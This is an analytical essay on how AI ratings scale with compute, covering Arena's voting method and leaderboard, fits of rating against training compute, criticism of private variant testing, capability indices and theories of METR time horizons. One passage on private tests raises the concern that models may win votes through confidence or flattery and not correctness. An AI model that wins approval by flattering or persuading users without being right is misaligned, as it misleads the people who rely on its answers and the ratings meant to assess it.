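Christiano preferred to compare ratings with spending on research and development. Very small teams wrote the earlier Go programs, while 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo. Thompson and colleagues find that the cost of the computers used for Go peaked in 2008, when the program MoGo ran on a supercomputer, and again with AlphaGo. Christiano expected a graph of ratings against total spending to be fairly smooth, but he had not checked, and he called this closer to a prediction than an account of what had happened. He argued that sudden jumps are less likely in a field where everyone is already investing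 heavily. Yudkowsky had no strong view on what the graph would show.

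## Language models: Arena ratings and benchmark indices against compute

Language models are seldom compared in a game with fixed rules, so rating them requires a different kind of contest. The best known is a public vote on the website Arena (launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later called LMArena). Its ratings use the same formula as chess ratings, but in the best available data a tenfold increase in training compute adds only about 55 points, a quarter of the gain in Connect Four.

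### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes the ratings as the coefficients of a logistic regression that predicts the winner, which is the same calculation as the maximum-likelihood fit for game results. Arena chose the Bradley-Terry model partly because other variables are easy to add.

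A model wins an Arena contest when a voter prefers its answer. Chiang and colleagues call "human satisfaction" the ultimate measure of a model. The rules of chess determine who has won, but an Arena voter can prefer a wrong answer. Unlike players in a game, the two models also don't respond to each other, so an adversary like the one that trapped KataGo couldn't steer its opponent into a losing position.

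Cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, are still possible. Suppose visitors send three kinds of prompt equally often. From best to worst, the models rank A, B, C on the first kind, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. A beats B on two of the three kinds, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so all three models get the same rating.

Easy prompts also limit how far apart two ratings can get, as draws do in chess. If both models answer half of the prompts so well that voters choose at random or declare ties, the stronger one can score at most 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points.

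Voters also respond to presentation. In 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced style control, which adjusts for the length of an answer and its number of headers, bold phrases and list items. The adjusted model is

log10(odds that A wins) = (r_A - r_B)/400 + g1 × d1 + g2 × d2 + g3 × d3 + g4 × d4

where each d is the difference between the two answers in one of these features, and each g is a weight that the fit estimates together with the ratings. Suppose that A and B are equally good in substance, but A always writes longer answers and the extra length multiplies its odds of winning by 1.5. A wins 60% of the votes, and a plain fit puts it 70 points ahead. With style control, the length term accounts for the 70 points and the two ratings are equal. The fit can separate the two effects because answers from the same model vary in length. But a longer answer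 may win because it is more complete, and in that case style control removes some real merit.

The site has since added other corrections. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it began converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. The fit now includes a term for each bias.

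### The leaderboard in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating | Expected score of the top model against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,520 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1,512 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,512 | 52% |
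| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 | 53% |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 1,493 | 55% |

The top models have similar ratings. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model that costs about a cent per task, is rated 1,305 and should score about 22% of the points against the leader.

Recent gains are small too. Claude Opus 4.6 joined the leaderboard in February 2026 and is still rated 1,503 in its stronger setting, so the best rating has risen by at most 24 points in nine months. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 are rated a point or two below Opus 4.6. The leaderboard ranks models on "everyday chat", and voters may no longer notice much difference on such prompts, so the small gains don't show that models have nearly stopped improving.

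Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a rating. With that many votes, the standard error is about 11 points if the opponents' ratings are well established and most matches are close. That is large relative to the 34 points separating first place from fifteenth, so Arena publishes a confidence interval for each rating and a range of possible ranks. At least one model in every comparison must be publicly available. New and leading models may appear more often than others, and Arena reweights the votes to compensate when it fits the ratings.

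The site can also retire models, so the pool changes constantly. The original GPT-4 from March 2023 is now 307th, two places below Granite 4.2 3B, which joined in September 2026. Even if IBM trained Granite's 3 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, it would have used 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The two models' relative ranking probably depends on a long chain of intermediate opponents, since old models rarely stay in the pool for years.

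Ratings from different fits are not comparable either. An example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a release of the site's rating software, uses votes published in July 2025 and gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,124 (95% interval 1,118 to 1,131). In Pimpale and colleagues' data from a few months earlier, the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo has nearly the same rating, 1,106, because the two fits put zero in different places. Arena (2026) gives the top model a rating of 1,549 on software prompts, calculated from a third of the votes, but for the same reason this doesn't mean the model is better at software than at other subjects.

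### The fit of rating against compute

Pimpale and colleagues made the main fit of Arena rating against training compute in February 2025, using 38 models with public weights and known size and training data. They measured compute in scaled FLOP, which corrects for overtraining. They also used a benchmark component, the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. They plotted both the rating and this component against compute and against release date, and fitted straight lines only to the frontier models. Each line accounted for more than 91% of the variation among those models (R² > 0.91).

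The paper gives no slope for Arena ratings, but its appendix lists the data. Only six of the 38 models are on the compute frontier.

| Model | Arena rating | Scaled training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,054 | 3 × 10^21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,140 | 7 × 10^21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,190 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1,219 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,247 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,259 | 4 × 10^24 |

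The compute figures here use Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. A least-squares line through the six points rises by about 55 points per tenfold increase in compute and has an R² of 0.91. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the slope is 57 points. At the 55-point slope, a model trained with ten times the compute of another has an expected score of 58% against it. The model would need about 20 million times the compute to have odds of ten to one.

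The high R² is weak evidence for a straight line. Frontier points rise from left to right by construction, and six rising points usually have an R² above 0.8. The slope also depends heavily on the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Without it, the slope falls to 41 and the other five points lie almost exactly on a line.

The compute figures are also too low for some models. Google trained the two smaller Gemma models by distillation, and Meta used larger Llama models to train Llama 3.2 1B, but the figures leave out the compute used to train those larger models. This puts half of the frontier too far to the left and makes the line flatter than it should be.

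As a check, the next table shows slopes within single model families, using Pimpale and colleagues' ratings and the standard 6 × N × D estimate of compute.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Arena ratings | Increase in compute | Elo points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B and 70B | 1,037 and 1,093 | 10 times | 56 |
| Llama 3 | 8B and 70B | 1,152 and 1,206 | 9 times | 57 |
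| Llama 3.1 | 8B and 405B | 1,176 and 1,268 | 53 times | 53 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 27B | 1,140 and 1,219 | 88 times | 41 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4B and 110B | 988 and 1,162 | 28 times | 121 |

The slopes for the three Llama families are close to that of the frontier line, although each family has at most three rated sizes. The Qwen1.5 slope is steep mainly because the 4B model is so weak; from 7B upwards, the slope is 77. A slope between 40 and 80 therefore looks reasonable for models of this period, which is well below every slope measured in the game experiments.

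Compute explains much less of the improvement over time. When the same 38 models are plotted by release date, the frontier rises by about 160 points a year. At 55 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 800 times more compute each year to match that rise through compute alone. Fivefold growth in compute and a threefold gain from better methods would together add only about 65 points a year.

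The difference probably comes mostly from post-training, which the threefold estimate leaves out and which can affect ratings more than a tenfold difference in compute. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with slightly less compute than Llama 2 70B and came out a year later, and its rating is 82 points higher. Meta raised the rating of its 70B model by 41 points in the three months between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, without a larger pre-training run. Several 7B models trained on 2 trillion tokens have ratings ranging from 1,005 to 1,091.

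All six models on the compute frontier came out between June and September 2024, so the line comes close to showing how much larger models gained at a single point in time. This makes it better evidence about the effect of compute than a scatter covering several years. The frontier includes no proprietary models, and OpenAI's o1 already had a rating of 1,335 when Pimpale and colleagues collected their data.

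### Private tests and persuasive answers

Willison (2025) points out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors now judge billions of dollars of spending by Arena ratings. Developers therefore have a strong reason to build models that win votes, whether or not doing so makes the models more capable.

The most detailed criticism is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined 2 million comparisons among 243 models. It found that some developers had tested many private variants of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

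Picking the best of many results inflates a rating even when all the variants are equally good. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-rated of 27 equal variants would be about 22 points too high on average. At a slope of 55 points per tenfold increase in compute, that equals the gain from using 2.5 times the training compute. In its reply, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It also objected that a graph showing gains of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread.

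The reply is persuasive about luck, because fresh votes after release gradually remove the advantage it gives. The site now marks the rating of a privately tested model as preliminary until it has enough of these votes. But fresh votes don't remove an advantage that comes from choosing the variant whose style voters like best. Arena considers that choice a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, while Singh and colleagues see it as fitting the model to the leaderboard. They recommended publishing every private result and allowing only about three variants at a time. The current rules still let developers test several variants and withdraw them.

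Llama 4 shows how large such an advantage can be. Willison recounts that the version that ranked near the top in 2025 was experimental and wasn't the one Meta released. In the example from LMArena, the experimental version is 6 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 161st and the released Llama 4 Maverick is 260th. Part of this difference may come from style control, which the example doesn't use.

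Singh and colleagues also found that developers had very unequal access to Arena's data. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. These data could help a developer train for the leaderboard. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, equivalent to about 200 Elo points. Arena's operators replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the prompts come from Arena, so the experiment still suggests that training on Arena data helps a model answer the kind of question asked there.

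Singh and colleagues also counted 205 models that the site had dropped without notice, against 47 on its official list of retired models. The Bradley-Terry fit assumes that the odds between any two models stay constant. If visitors start asking harder questions after a model leaves, its votes come from easier questions than its successors faced. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and it now keeps a public list of them.

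Votes may also reward persuasiveness. A reader who can't check an answer has to judge it by how convincing it sounds, and this will happen more often as models take on questthat few visitors could answer themselves. Style control doesn't solve the problem, because it accounts for length and formatting but not confidence or flattery. The concern is plausible, and the need for style control shows that presentation affects votes. But answers often sound convincing because they are correct, and the argument doesn't establish how much of the rise in ratings comes from persuasion.

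### Test scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Tests with known answers don't rely on voters. Epoch AI plots accuracy against training compute for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do little better than guessing. Above that, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, it rises by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

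Later models tend to lie above the line. DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 all do better than older models trained with the same compute. Qwen2.5 72B solved 58% of the MATH problems, while Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about five times as much compute, solved 45%.

These scores can be converted into Elo points if the test is treated as an opponent of fixed strength, as with the CoinRun levels. Between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, accuracy on MATH rose from 8% to 22%, or about 217 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 22% at 8B to 45% at 405B, or about 107 points per tenfold increase. The Arena ratings of the two families rose by 57 and 53 points per tenfold increase, respectively. Compute therefore seems to improve a model's mathematics two to four times as much as its appeal to voters.

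An improvement on one test may not carry over to others. Llama 3.1 8B matched Llama 3 70B on MATH with about a tenth of the compute, but it scored 25% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 30% for the older Llama 3 8B. The difference between the two GPQA Diamond scores is within the margin of error.

Accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line, because it stops at 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining scores from dozens of benchmarks of varying difficulty. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and a steepness for each benchmark, using the formula

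score = 1/(1 + e^(-steepness × (capability - difficulty)))

This is close to the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the opponent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The steepness determines how sharply scores rise around that point, much as consistency does in Bertrand and colleagues' rating model.

A model can be scored on the index without being run on every test. Models run on both old and new tests make it possible to compare those run on only one kind, just as a player who competes in two rating pools links their ratings. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

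Index points can't be converted to Elo points at a fixed rate, because a gain of 10 index points raises a model's score a lot when the model is near the midpoint of a benchmark's steep score curve, and hardly at all when the benchmark is far too easy for it.

Training compute plays no part in calculating the index, so plotting one against the other isn't circular. If capability rises by c points for each tenfold increase in compute, the formula implies that

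odds of success ∝ C^(steepness × c/2.303)

where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. A straight line on the graph is then a power law on every benchmark, with a different exponent for each. The plot still mixes compute with better methods, as any scatter of released models does.

The index and the Arena rating probably measure related but different abilities. Pimpale and colleagues found an R² of 0.74 between Arena ratings and their own benchmark component, so each leaves about a quarter of the variation in the other unexplained.

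### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, so a graph that plots scores against training compute alone can show several scores for the same trained network, depending on how long it reasons.

The effect of reasoning on a model's height on the graph depends on the measure. On the Arena leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each gain only 7 points from their "High" settings. The thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B ranks 173rd, below the ordinary version at 136th. Reasoning helps far more on mathematics. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini solved 81% of the MATH Level 5 problems at a time when Qwen2.5 72B, with 58%, was among the best models with a known compute figure.

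Epoch AI's graphs exclude o1 because there is no compute estimate for it, which makes the trend look flatter at the top. Plotting such models by their pre-training compute alone would make the trend look steeper, because their scores also reflect gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which pre-training compute doesn't include.

One solution is to fix the amount of play-time compute, as Jones did in his main Hex experiment. Language-model developers rarely publish how many operations a model uses per answer, but price is a rough substitute. Arena plots ratings against the median cost of a task. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating and costs $0.05 per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash is rated only 29 points lower and costs $0.01. Claude Fable 5.1 in its "Max" setting costs $0.46 and is rated 25 points below Gemini 4 Carbon. But cost reflects developers' pricing as well as compute,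 and the site has too little cost data to plot 315 of its models.

### Language models at the chessboard

Rating language models by their results in a real game would avoid the problems with voters and could put language models and game programs on the same scale. In August 2025, Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, opened its Game Arena with a chess knockout among eight general-purpose language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final.

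Such a knockout can't place language models on the engines' scale, because no engine took part. Placing them there would require games against engines of known strength, ideally a ladder of weakened ones like the solvers that Neumann and Gros built for Connect Four. The organisers would also have to decide how to treat illegal moves. If an illegal move forfeits the game, the rating partly measures how well the model keeps track of the board and follows the rules.

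On a graph that included both chess programs and language models, the compute axis would mean something different for each. All of AlphaZero's training compute goes to the game it plays, whereas most of a language model's goes to text unrelated to chess. Even the transformer that reached grandmaster level on Lichess was trained only on chess positions. The gap between such a program and a language model would largely reflect how much of each one's training was about chess.

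## Why ratings might rise with the logarithm of compute

No accepted theory explains why ratings should rise by equal amounts for equal multiples of training compute. The simplest candidate takes a few lines of algebra and predicts a straight line, but with the wrong slope.

### The highest random number wins

Jones noticed that his Hex agents behaved like the players in a toy game that Paul Christiano had pointed out to him. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, all from the same distribution, and the player with the highest number wins. If A draws n_A numbers and B draws n_B, each of the n_A + n_B numbers is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that it belongs to A is therefore

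chance that A wins = n_A/(n_A + n_B).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the number of draws as the strength. Strength is proportional to compute, so the compute exponent is exactly 1 and the slope is 400 Elo points per tenfold increase. The distribution makes no difference, because only the order of the numbers matters.

Jones speculates that training gives a Hex agent a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the player who picks the better strategy wins. He adds that, on his evidence, the resemblance between this theory and his results could only be called a coincidence. His caution was sensible, because the theory predicts a slope of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute for every game, while the measured slope is 500 in Hex and 220 in Connect Four and Pentago. The theory does explain why the odds of winning might depend only on the ratio of the players'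 compute.

Small changes to the toy game can raise or lower the slope. If many of the strategies an agent finds repeat ones it already has, ten times the compute might yield only 3.5 times as many distinct strategies, which gives a slope of about 220. If each game is instead a best of three contests, a player with twice the compute wins 74% of games rather than 67%, which gives a slope of about 600 over that doubling. But each change adds a number chosen to match the data, so the adjusted theory no longer predicts the slope.

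### Positions learned in order of frequency

Another possible explanation is the Zipf's law that Neumann and Gros found among board positions. The language-model theory behind their work, which Michaud and colleagues published in 2023, treats knowledge as a collection of separate skills, each needing the same amount of network capacity and learned in order of frequency. If those frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent α greater than 1, then the skills that a network with N parameters has not learned make up a share of

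unlearned share ∝ 1/N^(α - 1)

of the cases it meets. The avoidable part of its loss falls at the same rate, which gives a power law.

The formula doesn't carry over directly to board games, because the exponents for board positions are no higher than about 1, and at those values it no longer gives a falling share. But if the exponent is exactly 1 and the number of positions is finite, each tenfold increase in the number of positions an agent knows adds about the same amount to the share of play it covers. Coverage then rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of known positions, though this doesn't show that Elo does too.

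The best evidence that frequencies matter comes from Neumann and Gros's experiment with the temperature setting in Connect Four. The slope changed along with the exponent of the position frequencies, and they conclude that the change in the exponent was the cause. At the lowest temperatures, however, 75% to 90% of the positions came from a few games repeated over and over, so it is hard to tell which positions were responsible.

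The experiment also changed only the games used for rating. A stronger test would be to train networks of several sizes with rare positions made more common, then measure the slope again. The random-number theory gives a slope of 400 however often each position occurs, but a theory based on frequencies should predict a change.

### Tasks as opponents

The random-number idea has also led to a theory of how language models perform on long tasks. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures language models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had language models attempt the same tasks, and fitted the curve

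chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the average time of the people who succeeded, and h and β are constants fitted for each language model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The constant h is therefore the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length, and β sets its steepness.

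Jacob Hilton, who also worked on the Dota 2 scaling study, explains this shape in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A long task has more subtasks than a short one, so its hardest subtask is likely to be harder. In his version of the toy game, the task draws random numbers too, in proportion to its length, and the language model completes the task if its own highest number beats the task's highest. If h stands for the language model's number of draws, in the same units as t, the chance of success is

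h/(h + t)

which is METR's curve with β equal to 1. The time horizon is then the language model's Bradley-Terry strength, with the task as its opponent.

This predicts that β is close to 1 and similar for every language model. When Hilton refitted METR's data, β ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for GPT-3.5, with an average of 0.86 across 14 models. For people it was 0.56. Hilton points out that noisy task times would flatten the curves and lower β, which is a reasonable explanation for values slightly below 1. Combining people of different ability also flattens the human curve.

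*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests Hilton's theory more strictly, by fitting curves to part of METR's data for 26 AI systems and using them to predict the rest. A single β for all the systems predicted better than a separate β for each on 11 of 12 measures, as the theory would suggest. But tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. In Hilton's model, this means the longer tasks involve hardly more draws, which contradicts his assumption that the number of draws is proportional to a task's length.

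Hilton also roughly compared the theory with the history of chess. If each doubling of compute adds 120 points and compute doubles every 18 months, ratings should rise by about 800 points a decade. He thought this was a slight overestimate, but close to the fastest progress on record. The Swedish list's leaders gained only about 550 points a decade, and part of that came from better software, so the comparison gives the theory little support.

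### A constant chance of failure

Hilton was responding to a simpler theory from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that every minute of a task, measured in human time, carries the same risk of an error that ruins the attempt. The chance of success then decays like a radioactive sample,

chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

and the time horizon h is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

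| Task length as a multiple of the time horizon | Chance of success, Hilton | Chance of success, Ord |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 1/10 | 91% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 80% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% |

The curves differ most for tasks much longer than the horizon, where successes are rare and hard to measure. Ord judged that his curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) tested the same exponential form on 50 computational mathematics problems. With the problems grouped into bins, the fits had a median R² of 0.92 across 22 model configurations. Holmes and Schmitt call this moderate support, but binning averages away much of the scatter.

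The horizon for an 80% success rate should be a quarter of the 50% horizon according to Hilton, and about a third according to Ord. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't settle which is right. They are 15 and 59 minutes, almost exactly a quarter, but METR read both off its fitted curve, which for this model has a β of 1.01 and so gives that ratio automatically.

Ord preferred his curve partly because it has one free constant instead of two. Hilton answered that his own theory also has only one, since it fixes β at 1. He objected that a constant risk of failure leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, but admitted that his theory leaves out failures on anything but the hardest subtask. Ord replied that it was odd to compare only the highest numbers. He thought it more natural to assume that the agent must pass every subtask, with a chance of success that varies from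 one to the next. If the chances are all equal, this becomes Ord's theory, which he regarded as a first approximation and expected a better one to replace.

In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Ududec, of the UK's AI Security Institute, fitted a theory much like the gauntlet. He writes the chance of success as the product of the chances of getting through each step, given success on the steps before. The logarithm of this product is a sum, which he assumes grows as a power of the number of steps, plus noise. The errors in METR's curve are correlated between certain groups of language models. Ududec's fit removed this pattern, but a similar pattern between tasks remained, and he doesn't know its cause.

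Hamilton (2026) instead let the risk of failure change steadily during a task. In his fits, the risk fell as the task went on for every language model, and fell faster for people. This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, with each doing better for seven language models. But the two curves give very different estimates of reliable performance. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's.

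### Separating the accounts with repeated runs

A declining success curve doesn't show that the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose every task has a constant risk per minute, but some tasks are riskier than others. The successes on long tasks then come mostly from the safer ones, so the average success rate falls more and more slowly, as if the risk declined within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that any of METR's curves with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of constant-risk tasks.

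If the risks per minute follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average chance of success is exactly h/(h + t), which is Hilton's curve. So if an agent attempts each task only once, its results can't distinguish Hilton's theory from a mixture of tasks that each follow Ord's, no matter how many tasks it attempts.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help test these theories. At the 50% horizon, two attempts both succeed 25% of the time if each is an independent coin toss, and 50% of the time if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. The mixture of constant risks predicts 33%, as does Hilton's theory if the task's numbers stay the same and only the language model's are redrawn. At four times the horizon, this version of Hilton's theory predicts 6.7% and the mixture predicts 11.1%, so enough repeated runs on long tasks could show which fits better.

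METR's data already show that attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if they were independent. This is strong evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, although shared technical problems can also give attempts made together the same result.

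Contrary to Hamilton's analysis, Zhao's suggests that the risk of failure does not fall during a task, and may rise, for the five most capable language models in METR's older data. In the newer data, this result disappears for all ten leading models when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with people. The pattern in the older data could also arise if difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao recommends running agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths, to separate a change in risk during the task from differences between tasks.

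### From time horizon to Elo points

If Hilton's theory is right, a graph of time horizon against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, is also an Elo graph. The post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* reports that horizon rises as compute to the power 0.694, with an R² of 0.73. Release date predicted horizon better than compute did. Treating horizon as strength makes 0.694 the compute exponent, which gives

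slope = 400 × 0.694 ≈ 280 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute.

The language models don't play each other, but their results on the same tasks can be treated as a contest. Model A beats model B on a task if A completes it and B doesn't, and tasks that both complete or both fail aren't counted. If Hilton's formula holds and the models' successes are independent, A's odds of winning a counted task are h_A/h_B, whatever the task's length.

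| Assumption | What the evidence suggests | Effect on the estimate of 280 |
|---|---|---|
| β equals 1 | The average is 0.86 | Lowers it to about 240 |
| β is the same for every language model | A shared value predicts well | Probably small |
| A task's strength is proportional to its length | Difficulty is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes | Too high for horizons in that range |
| For tasks of a given length, one language model's success says nothing about another's | Some tasks are harder for all of them | Too low |
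| Compute alone lengthened the horizons | Later language models also used better methods | Too high as a return on compute |
| The compute figures are accurate and representative | Several reasoning models have no estimate | Unknown |

Better methods could account for much of the slope. If they triple effective compute each time developers increase training compute fivefold, the slope is only about 165 Elo points per tenfold increase in effective compute. Fitting only four GPT models lowers the exponent to 0.509, or about 200 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute, but those models also differ in their methods.

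Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that growth in compute also drives the discovery of better methods. In their theory, given steady past growth in both horizon and compute, horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. On that view, the larger slope reflects progress as a whole industry uses more compute, rather than the gain from enlarging one training run. They call their experimental evidence limited, and Fogelson and colleagues note that some of the horizons in this research are imputed from benchmark scores.

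Ord's original theory could also explain a straight line between horizon and compute. When a task consists of many independent steps, the horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the chance of error per step. If that chance falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute. The post *A slightly mechanistic theory* suggests that the chance of error may fall this way because more training data leaves fewer subtasks unfamiliar to the model.

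But with a constant risk of failure, there is no fixed conversion from horizon to Elo. Suppose one language model has a horizon of one hour and another has a horizon of two hours. Based on their odds of success, they are about 120 Elo points apart on very short tasks, 153 on a one-hour task and 280 on a four-hour task. The Elo slope therefore depends on the tasks in the test.

The estimate of 280 lies between the slopes for Connect Four and Hex, but it is about five times the slope of 55 for Arena ratings, so its closeness to the game results is weak evidence of a common law. A commenter on the original post suggested that the relation would be clearer if someone trained language models of many sizes, each with the best balance of size and data. Testing these models repeatedly on METR's tasks would show how much compute adds to the horizon when the method stays the same, and whether β is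 shared.

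## How to tell whether two trend lines differ

Published slopes of Elo rating against training compute range from about 55 to 500 points per tenfold increase in compute. Every claim that AI progress has sped up compares the slope in one period with the slope in another. Comparisons of slopes can fail because the slopes measure different things or because chance could have produced the difference between them.

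### Do the slopes share a unit?

Elo points measure the log-odds of winning a game in Hex, but of winning a vote on Arena. A model with ten times the compute has odds of about 18 to one of winning a game at Jones's slope of 500, and about 1.4 to one of winning a vote at a slope of 55. A game adds up the effects of many moves, while a vote is one noisy judgement, so the slopes don't show that compute helps nine times as much in Hex. If Arena decided each contest between the same two models by a majority of 101 independent votes, the model with ten times the compute would win about 94% of contests, and the slope would be about 490.

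The pool also matters, because draws, easy prompts and the choice of opponents widen or narrow the rating gaps. Two slopes are in the same unit if the ratings come from the same kind of contest, the same pool and the same fit. Two model families on one Arena leaderboard meet these conditions, as do two network designs that play Connect Four against each other.

Other measures have their own versions of this problem. *General capability*, a forum essay, argues that Elo's vertical axis has a real meaning in terms of winning chances, but only within the contest. It likens the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of a point. Even hours aren't always the same unit. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations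 of METR's time horizon predict. Both quantities are in hours of human work, but METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to score, while work inside a company is messier, so the two slopes can differ without either being wrong.

### One regression for both groups

If the slopes do share a unit, a single regression can compare them:

rating = a + b × log10(C) + d × G + g × G × log10(C) + error

G is 0 for models in the first group and 1 for models in the second. The first group's slope is b and the second's is b + g, so g is the difference between the slopes. The coefficient d is the gap between the lines at 1 FLOP, where log10(C) is zero, which isn't a useful comparison. Subtracting 24 from every log10(C) before fitting makes d the gap at 10^24 FLOP instead.

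The standard error of a slope depends on the scatter around the line and on how widely the models are spread along the compute axis:

standard error of slope = scatter/√(sum of squared distances from the average log10(C))

Two groups of eight models might each be spaced evenly over three orders of magnitude of training compute, with a typical scatter of 40 Elo points around each trend line. In each group, the squared deviations of log10 compute from its mean add up to 7.7, so each slope has a standard error of 40/√7.7, or about 14 points per tenfold increase in compute. The standard error of the difference between two independent slopes is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about 20 points here. With 16 models and four fitted coefficients, the difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 2.18 standard errors, or about 44 points.

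| | Three orders of magnitude | One order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each slope | 14 | 43 |
| Standard error of the difference | 20 | 61 |
| Smallest difference significant at 5% | 44 | 133 |
| True difference with an 80% chance of reaching significance | 62 | 186 |

The precision of a slope comparison depends mostly on the range of compute the models cover. Eight models per group spanning three orders of magnitude give about the same precision as 90 models per group spanning one.

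Suppose the fitted slopes are 100 and 130. The difference of 30 isn't statistically significant, and people often report such a result as "no difference". The 95% confidence interval is more useful. It runs from -14 to 74, so the second slope could be anywhere from 14 points lower than the first to 74 points higher. To claim that two slopes are the same, one has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 20 points in either direction, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. Here the upper end of the interval is far outside it.

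Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a difference. With enough models, a difference of 3 points per tenfold increase in compute could be significant, but over three orders of magnitude it adds up to only 9 points, which gives the higher-rated model an expected score of 51%. In the worked example, a difference of 40 points per tenfold increase would not be significant, yet over six orders of magnitude it would add up to 240 points, an expected score of 80%.

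### When the compute figures are wrong

Errors in ratings make a slope less certain, but errors in compute also make it too flat. The models that appear furthest to the right include some whose compute the analyst has overestimated, and their ratings are too low for that position. The opposite happens on the left. If the errors are unrelated to the true compute, the fitted slope shrinks on average by the factor

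V/(V + v)

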